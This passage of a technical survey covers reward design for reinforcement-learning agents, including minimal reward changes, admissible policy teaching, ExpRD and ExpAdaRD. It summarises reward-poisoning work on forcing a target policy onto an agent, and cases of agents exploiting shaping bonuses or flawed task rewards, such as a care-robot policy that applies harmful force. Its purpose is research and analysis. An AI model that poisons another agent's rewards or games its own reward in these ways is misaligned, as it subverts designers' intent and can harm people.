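Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 0. The second action is the target, and ε = 0.1. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the future return is the same after either one, and the only constraint is r̂₂ − r̂₁ ≥ 0.1. The original difference is −1, so it has to rise by at least 1.1. The sum of squared changes is smallest when the designer splits an increase of 1.1 evenly, lowering the first reward from 1 to 0.45 and raising the second from 0 to 0.55.

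A different measure of distance can make a different reward the closest. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute change.

| New rewards | L1 | L2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| −0.1 and 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

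These rewards are equally good under the L1 norm, while the even split is best under the other two norms. Ma and colleagues point out that in larger problems the L1 norm can give a solution that changes only a small fraction of the rewards, which is useful for a designer who has to check or justify every change.

The example also shows why the margin ε must be positive. With ε = 0, the closest solution would be 0.5 and 0.5, a tie that gives the agent no reason to choose the target. If the constraint only required the second reward to be larger by any amount, there would be no closest solution, because the designer could always make the difference a little smaller.

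A small distance between the original and modified rewards is a poor guide to the effect of the change. Ma and colleagues consider two states in which staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, with γ = 0.9. The closest reward in the L2 norm that makes moving optimal by a margin of 1 in both states gives 0 for staying and 1 for moving. Potential-based shaping with V\* gives 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Both rewards differ from the original by 1 in all four entries, an L2 distance of 2. The first reverses the optimal policy, while the second preserves it and lets value iteration, a standard planning method, converge in one step.

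### How large the change has to be

The cost depends mainly on how bad the target policy is under the original reward. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best other action beats the target action in Q\*, plus ε (or zero if that sum is negative). If r̂ differs from r by at most δ at each step, no action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), so the difference between two action values changes by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The largest change is therefore at least ½(1 − γ)Δ. With N pairs of states and actions, and the Lp norm as the measure of distance, Ma and colleagues prove that

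½(1 − γ)Δ ≤ ‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ · N^(1/p).

For the maximum norm, the last factor is 1. In the one-state example Δ is 1.1, and with γ = 0 both bounds on the largest change equal the true value, 0.55. With γ = 0.9 the true value is still 0.55, but the bounds are 0.055 and 1.045. The bounds are easy to compute and give a rough idea of how much the reward must change, but they become less informative as γ approaches 1.

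In one of Ma and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent's best policy under the original rewards was to walk to a nearby goal worth 1, and the target policy was to walk to a more distant goal worth 2. The change in rewards needed to induce the target policy had an L2 norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, define the margin differently. They score each policy by its average reward per step and require the target policy's score to exceed every other policy's by at least ε. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million other deterministic policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. They prove that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state, and there are only 30 of these in the ten-state example.

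They also solve a version in which the designer may not change the rewards of the target actions. An agent that follows the target policy then earns exactly what it would have earned under r, and the designer pays only when the agent deviates. The solution is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − max(0, Q^π⁺(s, a) − V^π⁺(s) + ε/μ(s))

for every action other than the target. The values are those of the target policy under r, and μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s if it always takes action a there and otherwise follows the target. (For average rewards, Q and V measure reward relative to the policy's average.) Fixing the target's rewards also fixes the value of every state, so each remaining reward has its own separate constraint. Reducing each one as little as possible is therefore optimal in every norm. In the one-state example, this gives −0.1 and 0, with an L2 cost of 1.1 instead of 0.78.

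Because of the term ε/μ(s), a margin on the score can require much larger action gaps than the same margin on action values. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state, a mistake there hardly affects the score, so the designer has to make the action gap in that state 10 for the mistake to lower the score by 0.1.

### Any policy from an allowed set

A designer may not care which policy the agent learns as long as it avoids certain actions. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, give the example of an agent that likes to walk on grass the designer wants to protect. The designer specifies the allowed actions in each state and looks for a reward under which every deterministic policy within ε of the best score uses only allowed actions in the states it visits. The objective is to minimize

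‖r̂ − r‖₂ − λ · score(π),

where the score counts the original reward, λ sets its importance, and π is the worst of those near-optimal policies.

Allowing more policies never increases how much the reward must change, but it makes the smallest change much harder to find. Suppose the designer allows the first two of three actions in a state. Rewards of 1, −1 and 0.5 make the first action best, and rewards of −1, 1 and 0.5 make the second best, so both sets are acceptable. Their average is 0, 0 and 0.5, which makes the forbidden action best. The acceptable rewards therefore do not form a convex set. Finding the smallest change is manageable for any single allowed policy, but there may be exponentially many of them.

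Banihashem and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when λ is zero, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Approximating the minimum to within a factor that grows almost as fast as √(|S||A|) is also NP-hard. For 10,000 state-action pairs, this square root is 100.

The difficulty disappears if actions do not affect which state comes next. The designer can then treat each state separately and should target the allowed action with the highest original reward. The solution lowers every competing reward above some level x to x, raises the target's reward to x plus the margin, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. For example, take a state that the agent always occupies, with forbidden actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.2, an allowed action worth 0, and ε = 0.1. The solution lowers the rewards of 1 and 0.9 to 0.6, keeps the reward of 0.2, and raises the target's reward from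 0 to 0.7. The level x is 0.6 because the total reduction, 0.4 + 0.3, then equals the increase in the target's reward.

For general problems, Banihashem and colleagues bound the cost when the designer picks one allowed policy and makes it optimal. Let D be the score the agent loses if it follows the best allowed policy instead of the best policy overall. The size of the reward change plus λ times the lost score is then at least (λ + (1 − γ)/2)D and at most

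(λ + 1/μ_min)D + (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|),

where μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits at all. This share can be tiny, which makes the upper bound very loose.

Their algorithm is a local search that starts with the best allowed policy and estimates how much the reward must change to make that policy optimal. It then forbids the policy's action in one of the visited states, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps it if the objective improves. The search stops when no such change helps. The result is never worse than the starting point, but the search can miss the best solution. The table compares the algorithm with two simpler ways of choosing the target policy on three small navigation tasks (λ = 1, ε = 0.1, lower is better).

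| Task | Best allowed policy | Policy with the smallest worst-case loss in Q\* | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoiding an action that may be hacked | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Staying off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the grass task, the local search led the agent to a different goal from the one the best allowed policy reaches. The agent earned less of the original reward at that goal, but getting it to go there took a smaller change to the reward function. A designer who cares more about performance than about small changes therefore needs a larger λ.

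### Paying for behaviour within a budget

The designer can also limit the size of the change and look for the change that achieves the most within that limit. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal and an agent with different rewards. The principal may add non-negative bonuses to the agent's reward, up to a total of B over all states and actions, and the agent then chooses the policy that maximizes its modified reward. The principal wants that policy to earn as much as possible of the principal's own reward, which corresponds to the task reward. For example, a navigation app might offer its users coupons for taking certain roads.

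This problem is also NP-hard, because it includes as a special case the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. Suppose chance puts the agent in one of three situations, and in each it can take an action that helps the principal. These actions reduce the agent's own reward by 6, 5 and 5, and are worth 7, 5 and 5 to the principal. The principal has a budget of 10 to offset these losses. Inducing the most valuable action uses 6 and leaves too little for another, so the principal should induce the other two.

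According to Ben-Porat and colleagues, Zhang and Parkes solved this kind of problem with a mixed integer program, which can take exponential time. Yu and Ho instead assumed an agent that is not perfectly rational, which makes the problem continuous. With a perfectly rational agent, two almost identical bonuses can lead to very different behaviour, so gradient methods help little.

Ben-Porat and colleagues give efficient approximation algorithms for two kinds of environment. In the first, the states form a tree with random transitions. To make the agent switch to action a in state s, the principal must add a bonus equal to what the agent loses by switching, Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a), where π is the agent's original policy and Q gives its original values. This bonus leaves the agent's value in s unchanged, so the bonuses needed higher up the tree do not change. The algorithm can therefore work from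 the leaves to the root, dividing the budget among the branches. With a budget of (1 + α)B, it achieves at least what the best solution achieves with B, and its running time grows in proportion to 1/α³.

The second kind of environment has a fixed number of steps and no randomness. In it, a budget of B is enough to induce a policy exactly when the agent's own return from that policy is at most B below its best return. In one example, the agent's best path gives it 8 and the principal 2, another gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. Inducing the second path takes a budget of 1, and inducing the third takes 2. The algorithm keeps a list of these pairs of returns for each state and discards any pair that is worse for both sides than another. If all rewards are multiples of some small unit, the result is exact.

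These bonuses leave the agent indifferent between its old policy and the new one. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume in their basic model that the agent then chooses the policy the principal prefers. An agent that learns by trial and error has no reason to do so, and the principal would have to make the bonuses slightly larger to give the new policy a higher return than the old one.

Changing an agent's rewards is a more reliable way to induce a target policy than changing the behaviour of another agent. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a designer who controls only the policy of a second agent in the same environment. Some target policies are impossible to induce this way, and checking whether a given target is possible is computationally intractable.

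### When the designer lacks information

All these methods use the environment's dynamics and the agent's current reward. If the designer only has estimates, a change that is just large enough for the estimated environment may be too small for the real one. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) handle this by collecting data, forming a set of plausible environments and requiring the margin to hold in all of them.

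If the target actions' rewards stay fixed, the closed-form solution extends to this case. A set of reductions works in an environment exactly when each reduction is at least as large as the formula gives for that environment, so for each state and action the designer takes the largest reduction the formula gives across the plausible environments. In the one-state example, suppose the designer knows only that the first reward lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1. The first reward then has to fall by 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.4 instead of 1.1.

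The designer may also not know the agent's own reward. Observed behaviour identifies that reward at best up to potential-based shaping, an ambiguity that Kusaka and colleagues had to remove. A designer who adds bonuses without changing the dynamics can ignore this ambiguity. Shaping does not change the differences between action values in a state, so the smallest sufficient bonus stays the same.

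Recovering even that much requires an agent that chooses somewhat randomly, so that how often it picks each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another. Kusaka and colleagues assume such an agent. But these frequencies determine its reward only relative to its level of randomness, which the designer therefore needs to know to set the size of a bonus. An agent that always picks its favourite action reveals only which one it prefers. In the one-state example, it would choose the first action whether the rewards were 1 and 0 or 100 and 0, so the designer would have to offer bonuses of different sizes and see which ones change its behaviour.

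### The margin and the speed of learning

The margin is the only part of this problem that relates to learning speed. Rakhsha and colleagues bound the expected number of steps on which a learning agent departs from the target policy by a constant times

(regret + 2 · max|V|) / ε,

where the regret is the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start, and V is the value function of the target policy. Both are measured under r̂. With the regret unchanged, doubling ε halves the bound. A larger ε also requires a larger change to the reward, however, and an objective that minimizes the change has no reason to exceed the margin the designer sets.

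The reward that changes the original least can therefore be slow to learn from. In the one-state example, suppose each observed reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. With rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, the agent has to try each action about 800 times before the true difference equals two standard errors. With rewards of 0 and 1, it has to try each action only about eight times, while the L2 distance from the original reward rises only from 0.78 to 1.41.

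If the target policy is already optimal for the task, minimal change may not help. In the corridor with n = 10 and γ = 0.9, walking right is optimal, and the smallest action gap is 0.039, in cell 0. For any ε below that, the closest acceptable reward is the task reward itself, and the agent still has to wander until it finds the goal. For ε = 0.05, lowering the reward for stepping into the wall by 0.012 is enough, but this gives the agent no information about which way to go in the other cells.

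An agent would learn much faster from the reward that Ma and colleagues use to prove that a solution exists. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this reward is 0.1 for every step to the right and −0.9 for every step to the left, so the immediate reward is enough to identify the correct action. But it is much further from the task reward, so it doesn't solve the minimization problem. Devidze's method ExpRD also starts from a known optimal policy, but it optimizes for informativeness instead of closeness to the original reward.

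## Sparse rewards that people can read and agents can learn from quickly

The rewards that agents learn from fastest are often the hardest for people to read. Potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential lets an agent choose correctly without looking ahead, but it puts non-zero rewards in almost every state. In a grid of 49 cells with four actions, a person checking the reward would have to read 196 entries. The task reward in the same grid may be a single number at the goal, which is easy to read but slow for an agent to learn from.

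*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents ExpRD, a method for finding rewards between these extremes. The designer chooses how many states besides the goal may carry a reward, and ExpRD searches for the most informative reward within that limit.

### The informativeness score

The designer starts with the task reward r, which is non-zero only in goal states, and an optimal policy π⁺. For a candidate reward r̂, let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s, follows π⁺ afterwards, and stops counting after h further steps. The optimality gap at horizon h is

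δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π⁺(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

At h = 0, the gap compares only immediate rewards, and with no limit on h, it is the ordinary difference in value. If the gap is positive at a small h, the agent can tell the right action from the wrong one within a few steps.

Let δ\*(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) be the full gap under the task reward. The informativeness score in the main experiments is

I(r̂) = − Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a max(0, δ\*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)),

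where the sums run over a chosen set of horizons, all states, and all actions that are not optimal for the task. The score subtracts whatever a gap lacks compared with the full gap and gives no credit for exceeding it, so the highest possible score is zero.

Potential-based shaping with V\* reaches this maximum because the best action in every state gives a reward of zero and a wrong one immediately brings a penalty of the full δ\*(s, a). The full gap is therefore present at every horizon.

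ExpRD maximizes the score under three constraints. No reward may exceed a fixed size, at most B states besides the goal states may have non-zero rewards, and the target action must remain clearly best:

Q̂(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + min_b δ\*(s, b),

for every action a that is not optimal for the task, with the minimum taken over the same actions. Here Q̂ is the value under r̂ with no limit on the horizon. Minimal-change reward design uses a similar constraint, but there the designer chooses the margin, while here the task sets it separately in each state.

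The third constraint is meant to ensure weak invariance, which means that every policy optimal for r̂ is also optimal for the task. Unlike potential-based shaping, weak invariance allows some task-optimal policies not to be optimal for r̂, so ExpRD can set most rewards to zero.

If the task has several optimal policies, the designer can save computation by applying the constraint to only some of them, and the experiments use just one. But the constraint then doesn't limit the reward for an optimal action that the chosen policy never takes. A large bonus for that action could lead the agent to take a detour to collect it, making its policy suboptimal for the task. Applying the constraint to all optimal policies prevents this.

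### The score in a four-cell corridor

In the corridor with n = 4 and γ = 0.9, the agent acts in cells 0 to 3. Stepping right from cell 3 earns 1 and ends the episode, so cell 3 is the goal state in ExpRD's terms. One wrong step to the left reduces the discounted return by 0.0729 in cell 0, 0.1539 in cell 1, 0.171 in cell 2 and 0.19 in cell 3. This example uses horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, as in the ExpRD experiments, and no reward may exceed 1 in absolute value.

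With the goal reward alone, all gaps are complete from h = 4 onwards, because even an agent that starts with a wrong step has reached the goal by then. At h = 1 the count covers only two steps, so an agent cannot reach the goal from cells 0 and 1. The gaps at both cells are therefore zero, and the score is −(0.0729 + 0.1539) = −0.2268.

Now let B = 1. The best use of cell 1 is a penalty of at least 0.1539 for stepping left. A bonus for stepping right from cell 1 is a natural subgoal, but if it is above 0.19, the agent does better by going back from cell 2 to collect it again. ExpRD rules out even a smaller bonus because it would shrink the gap in cell 2 below its original 0.171, and the goal reward is already at its limit and cannot make up the difference.

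Cell 0 is a better choice. Suppose stepping right from it carries a penalty of 0.171 and stepping left, into the wall, a penalty of 0.09. An agent in cell 1 then has a reason not to step back, since it would incur the 0.171 penalty when it left cell 0 again. In cell 0, stepping left and then right gives a penalty of 0.09 plus a discounted 0.1539, which is 0.0729 more than stepping right at once.

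| Training reward | Rewarded states | Gaps at h = 1 in cells 0, 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 1 | 0, 0, 0.9, 1 | −0.2268 |
| Goal, and −0.1539 for left in cell 1 | 2 | 0, 0.1539, 0.9, 1 | −0.0729 |
| Goal, and −0.171 for right and −0.09 for left in cell 0 | 2 | 0.0729, 0.1539, 0.9, 1 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping with V\* | 4 | 0.0729, 0.1539, 0.171, 0.19 | 0 |

One extra rewarded state is therefore enough to match the score of potential-based shaping. It would not be enough in a longer corridor, because at h = 1 a reward in cell 0 does not affect the gaps in cells beyond cell 1.

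### Choosing which states carry a reward

If the designer has already chosen which states to reward, standard software can find the best rewards for them. Each gap is a linear function of the rewards, so the score is concave and the constraints are linear. A solution always exists because the task reward meets every constraint.

Choosing the states is much harder. In a grid with 48 cells besides the goal, there are about 1.7 million ways to pick five. ExpRD uses a greedy method. It tries each remaining state in turn, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until it has chosen B states. For five states in this grid, it solves 230 optimization problems. The designer can also add a term to the objective that favours states already believed to be important, such as doorways.

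Devidze and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy method when the score includes a small penalty on large rewards. The states it chooses achieve at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible set's improvement in the score over having no subgoals. The constant c depends on the curvature of the score and on how strongly the score responds to rewards in states not yet chosen. Because c is always below 1, the guaranteed fraction is never more than 63%, and with c = 0.1 it is about 10%. The proof also assumes a smooth score, so it does not strictly cover the score used in the main experiments, which has a kink where each gap reaches its full size.

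Each optimization problem has one variable for every state-action pair, and the number of constraints is proportional to the number of pairs times the number of horizons and listed policies. The 49-cell grid has 196 variables and on the order of a thousand constraints, but a large environment would have far too many of both. Devidze and colleagues suggest looking for formulations that avoid listing every constraint.

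For now, they handle larger environments by grouping similar states. They average the transition probabilities and task rewards within each group, which gives a model small enough to solve. ExpRD designs a reward for this model, and every original state gets the reward of its group. If the states in each group are similar enough, any policy optimal for the resulting reward is nearly optimal for the task.

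### Experiments with rooms and a key

The first test environment is the 49-cell grid, divided into four rooms. The agent earns 10 for stepping right in the top right corner, which ends the episode. Two moves in the bottom left corner also end the episode but earn nothing. The environment replaces one action in ten with a different one, and γ is 0.95. The agent learns by Q-learning in episodes of at most 50 steps, and the results are averages over 40 runs.

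Devidze and colleagues tested a hand-made reward without the constraint. In five important cells, including entrances to the rooms, it gave +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. Agents trained on this reward settled on poor behaviour. A likely reason is that an agent could loop forever and collect +1 on every second step. This would add up to about 10.3 in discounted reward, more than the goal is worth.

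ExpRD used the same five cells without this problem. It also worked when it chose the cells itself, and it did about as well with three of those as with the five that people had picked. Potential-based shaping with V\* made learning trivial, as expected. Devidze and colleagues conclude that ExpRD's reward with five chosen cells balances learning speed and sparseness well.

In the second environment, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It must pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to the goal between 0.9 and 1. Because the agent's position is continuous, Devidze and colleagues divided the line into 20 segments. Counting each segment once with the key and once without gives 40 groups of states. The Q-learning agent used a finer division of the line.

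Agents did not learn the task from the task reward alone. Learning improved greatly with potential-based shaping and with ExpRD's reward, both when B = 5 and when the number of groups had no limit. With B = 5, ExpRD gave a large positive reward for picking up the key, which is safe because the agent can collect it only once.

These environments are small, and the designer had an exact or nearly exact solution for each. The score also assumes that the agent acts optimally after its first action. An untrained agent does not, so even a large gap at a short horizon may be hard for it to detect. In the corridor, the gap of 0.9 in cell 2 depends on the agent stepping right in cell 3, which an untrained agent does only half the time.

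### A score that depends on the learner

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed score with one that depends on the learner's current policy. Their method, ExpAdaRD, alternates between designing a reward based on that policy and updating the policy using the new reward.

One way to score a reward is to let the learner make one update and measure how good the new policy is. ExpAdaRD calculates the effect of that update instead of running it, using the same stand-in learner as ExploRS, a softmax policy that takes one step of size α.

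1. Let π be the learner's policy and μ(s) the share of time it spends in state s. If the learner counts only immediate rewards, the logit for action a changes by α μ(s) π(a | s) [r̂(s, a) − r̄(s)], where r̄(s) is the average training reward in s under π.
2. Let A⁺(s, a) be the advantage of action a under the task reward if the agent follows the target policy afterwards, Ā⁺(s) its average under π, and μ⁺(s) the share of time the target policy spends in s. Raising the logit changes the quality of the learner's policy at the rate μ⁺(s) π(a | s) [A⁺(s, a) − Ā⁺(s)].
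3. Multiplying the two, adding up over states and actions, and dropping the constant α gives the score:

I(r̂) = Σ_s μ(s) μ⁺(s) Σ_a π(a | s)² [A⁺(s, a) − Ā⁺(s)] [r̂(s, a) − r̄(s)].

A reward function scores well if it gives higher values to better actions in states that both the learner and the target policy visit. This criterion closely resembles the meta-gradient in ExploRS, but the teacher computes the advantages from a known policy, while an agent using ExploRS has to estimate them from experience.

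In the two-action problem with task rewards of 1 and 0, let p be the probability that the learner picks the good action and D the difference between the two training rewards. The score is 2p²(1 − p)²D. It is 0.125D for an undecided learner (p = 0.5) but only 0.0162D for a learner with p = 0.9, so the teacher can concentrate on states where the learner still needs help.

But the score is also 0.0162D when p = 0.1, so a state where the learner is almost certain of the wrong action gets equally little weight. This is because a softmax policy barely responds to a single update when its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. So when several states share one reward entry, the states where the learner is undecided largely determine the entry's value.

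Devidze and colleagues also prove that the learner can converge quickly in a simplified case where the teacher can set every reward freely up to a fixed size and the learner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In each round, the teacher gives the maximum reward to actions that are better than the learner's average and the minimum to the rest. The learner drops the worse actions, which raises its average, so the next round removes more actions. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of actions, however many states there are.

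Learning is fast in this proof because the teacher already knows the advantage of every action and puts a reward on every state. The proof also requires the teacher to keep the reward for a dropped action low. The score does not ensure this, because an action that the learner never takes does not affect the score.

### Rewards with a tree structure

In practice, ExpAdaRD adds constraints that keep the target policy optimal and the reward simple. The optimality constraint prevents any action from having a higher advantage under r̂ than under the task reward. Unlike ExpRD's constraint, it also covers optimal actions that the target policy does not take, so r̂ cannot lead the agent into a detour by rewarding one of them too much.

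ExpAdaRD keeps rewards simple by requiring all states in a group to share one reward for each action. In the new version of the room environment, the groups are nine square blocks and the goal cell, so with four actions the reward consists of 40 numbers. In the key environment, which is now a chain of separate positions, a tree of yes-or-no questions sorts the states into five groups by whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the key's or the goal's location. With three actions, the reward consists of 15 numbers, and a person can find the reward for any action by answering the questions.

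The learner was REINFORCE, which in one test started with all actions equally likely. Another test used five kinds of learner, each prone to different mistakes. In the rooms, for example, they chose a poor action at various doorways with probability 0.5. Devidze and colleagues compared ExpAdaRD with the task reward, ExpRD, and a reward that met the constraints but did not maximize any score.

In both environments, learners improved significantly faster with ExpAdaRD than with any alternative. In the rooms, the advantage was larger for the mixed group, as one would expect if a fixed reward cannot suit every learner equally well. No learner started out almost certain of a wrong action, which is when the score gives the least guidance.

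ExpAdaRD's score always rises as the differences between rewards grow, while ExpRD's score stops rising once they reach the full gap. Devidze and colleagues observed that ExpAdaRD quickly assigned large rewards. Because all methods used the same learner settings, some of the improvement may come from larger policy steps rather than from the pattern of the rewards.

The second detail is how often the reward has to change. In the main experiments, the learner updated its policy every two episodes and the teacher revised the reward every five. Revising it only every 100 or 1,000 episodes reduced the variance between runs and left overall performance unchanged, so these tasks don't need frequent revisions. Revising less often also leaves people with fewer versions of the reward to read. Revisions every five episodes would produce 40,000 versions over the 200,000 episodes that Devidze and colleagues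 plot. They also warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable.

### When the designer already has a solution

Both methods need a good policy before they can design a reward that teaches it. If the learner is a program that could run this policy, the designer should usually just copy the policy to the learner.

Copying is impossible when the learner is a person. One example from Devidze and colleagues is a beginner who builds programs from visual blocks. A few well-placed rewards could mark useful intermediate steps without revealing the whole solution, and a beginner might find them easier to remember than a different number for every situation.

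Whether a designer can use one reward to train many agents depends on how the agents differ. Agents with different networks or learning algorithms may be unable to use the same policy parameters, but they can all train on the same reward. If the agents have different bodies, their actions have different effects, and the designed reward may no longer make the right policy optimal. Designing a reward is also useful when states are grouped, because the designer can solve the coarse model with little computation and let the agent learn the details in the full environment.

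The target policy doesn't always have to be optimal. In the simplified proof for ExpAdaRD, the learner converges to the policy that picks the best action in each state, assuming the agent follows the teacher's policy afterwards. This policy is at least as good as the teacher's, so an agent can outperform an imperfect teacher. However, the constraints that guarantee optimal behaviour on the task still require an optimal target policy.

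The third use is auditing. A reviewer checking whether someone has tampered with a reward can inspect six rewarded states more easily than 49. But whether those rewards lead to the right behaviour also depends on how the environment responds to actions. The reviewer still has to compute the optimal policy, and having more zero rewards does little to simplify that computation.

### Whether a sparse reward is a readable one

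ExpRD counts the states with a non-zero reward and treats a low count as a sign that people can understand the reward. But the count ignores how many actions in each of those states have a reward, so with five subgoals, one goal and four actions, a reader may still have to make sense of 24 different numbers.

Even two extra numbers can mislead a reader in the corridor. In the reward with the best score, the correct action in cell 0 has a penalty of 0.171, while the wrong action, stepping into the wall, has a penalty of only 0.09. A reader who compared them would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to step into the wall. Raising the wrong action's penalty to 1 would make the intention obvious without changing the score or the number of rewarded states, but ExpRD's objective does not favour the clearer version.

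Some dense rewards, however, are easy to understand. A penalty of 1 for every step gives every state a non-zero reward, so it gets the worst possible score on ExpRD's count of non-zero entries, yet one short sentence describes it completely. The length of the shortest accurate description may be a better measure of readability. The tree-structured rewards come closer to this idea, since a reader needs only a few questions and the rewards for each answer. But the designer has to supply the tree, and Devidze and colleagues leave finding a good one automatically to future work.

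All the experiments on ExpRD and ExpAdaRD used simulated learners, so they measure how fast algorithms learn, not how well people understand the rewards. Devidze hypothesizes that these rewards would also help people and proposes testing this with trainees in surgical simulators, some of whom would get informative, interpretable rewards while others got standard dense or success-only rewards. That study would measure whether people learn skills faster, which matters most for teaching. For auditing, a better test would be to show people a reward and ask them to predict what an agent trained on it will do. A reward could pass one test and fail the other, because a student can benefit from a reward without understanding why it is there.

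## Whether an outer loop that maximizes task return keeps the reward faithful

Most learned rewards are too complex for a person to check by reading them, so designers who use bilevel optimization usually rely on the outer problem to check them. Gupta and colleagues describe their two-level objective as a safeguard against supplied rewards that conflict with the designer's goals.

1. The outer problem scores each training reward by the task return of the policy it produces.
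2. A reward that misleads the agent produces a policy with a low task return.
3. The outer problem therefore rejects misleading rewards, and the reward it keeps is faithful to the task.

BARFI's grid world, where the outer problem turned a misleading bonus into a penalty, shows that this can work. But the conclusion depends on four premises:

- The outer problem accurately judges how a reward affects the trained policy.
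- The task reward expresses what the designer wants.
- Anyone who uses the reward later has the same learner, training budget and environment.
- Only the resulting policy matters, not the reward.

### A bonus that helps at first and misleads later

Take the corridor with n = 10 and γ = 0.99, and add a bonus b for every entry into cell 8, two steps from the goal. Reaching the goal still earns 1 and ends the episode. For an agent in cell 8, walking to the goal is worth γ = 0.99, because the reward arrives on the second step. The agent can also step away and come back forever, which is worth

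γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²).

Circling beats finishing once b exceeds 1 − γ², which is about 0.02. With b = 0.05, circling is worth 2.49, so the best policy for the training reward never reaches the goal. (A matching charge for leaving the cell, as in potential-based shaping, would remove the incentive.)

The same bonus speeds up early learning. Suppose a softmax policy with separate logits for each cell starts at random and takes one small, exact policy-gradient step. Compared with no bonus, b = 0.05 makes the push to the right 20% stronger in cells 0 to 7, 34% weaker in cell 8 and 73% weaker in cell 9, though it still points towards the goal in both. The task return rises about 14% more than it would without the bonus. A method that scores a reward after one small update, as LIRPG does, would therefore raise b at this stage, even past the level at which circling becomes optimal.

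| Policy | Average steps to the goal | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Random in every cell | 110 | 0.43 |
| Right in cells 0 to 7, random in cells 8 and 9 | 16 | 0.86 |
| Best for the task | 10 | 0.91 |
| Best for the training reward with b = 0.05 | never arrives | 0 |

An agent partway through training might resemble the second row, and scoring it at that point would give the bonus a high rating in the outer loop. But for this agent, stepping back from cell 9 is worth 1.11 in training reward and stepping into the goal is worth only 1, so further training on the same reward would teach it to step back instead of entering the goal. An outer loop that keeps adjusting b can correct this once the task return starts to fall. If the designer stops the search early, the reward they keep will have the same effect on any agent trained for longer.

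This is another case of short-horizon bias. BARFI differentiates at convergence, where the circling would be visible, but the gradient may not help, because once the agent circles, its task return is zero and stays zero if b changes slightly.

### When the task reward leaves something out

The outer problem cannot correct a mistake in r, because it maximizes r. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 comparison, tests how much this matters for language-model searches like Eureka. Two of its authors watched recordings of trained policies and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so in the way they expected.

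The raters' completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 in Assistax, a simulator for care robots, and 0.26 in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids. In HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned similar rewards, so the reward function was at fault, not just the learning algorithm.

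The raters were two authors judging their own experiments, which is weak evidence of what people in general want. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), and a strange gait is a fault only if the designer cares about gait. But one policy had a fault that does not depend on taste. It scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

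*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger search methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. Other outer loops can cause the same gap. For example, BiPaRS and BARFI learned to override torque penalties that were missing from r.

### Rewards that fit one learner

The outer loop shows only that a reward works for the learner it was tested with. In the corridor, a bonus of b = 0.05 is harmless at γ = 0.9, where the agent gains by circling only if b exceeds 0.19, but harmful at γ = 0.99. BARFI lowers the agent's discount factor, so a reward it has tuned could mislead a later agent with a higher one.

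*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem reward overfitting. The paper defines a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward is overfit to some contexts if another reward does worse in those contexts but better across a wider range of contexts.

Researchers tested for overfitting in Singh and colleagues' world of food and water, with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, with ten runs per reward, and ranked the rewards by the task return collected during training. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. For 107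 rewards written by people, the rankings under four learning algorithms had pairwise correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

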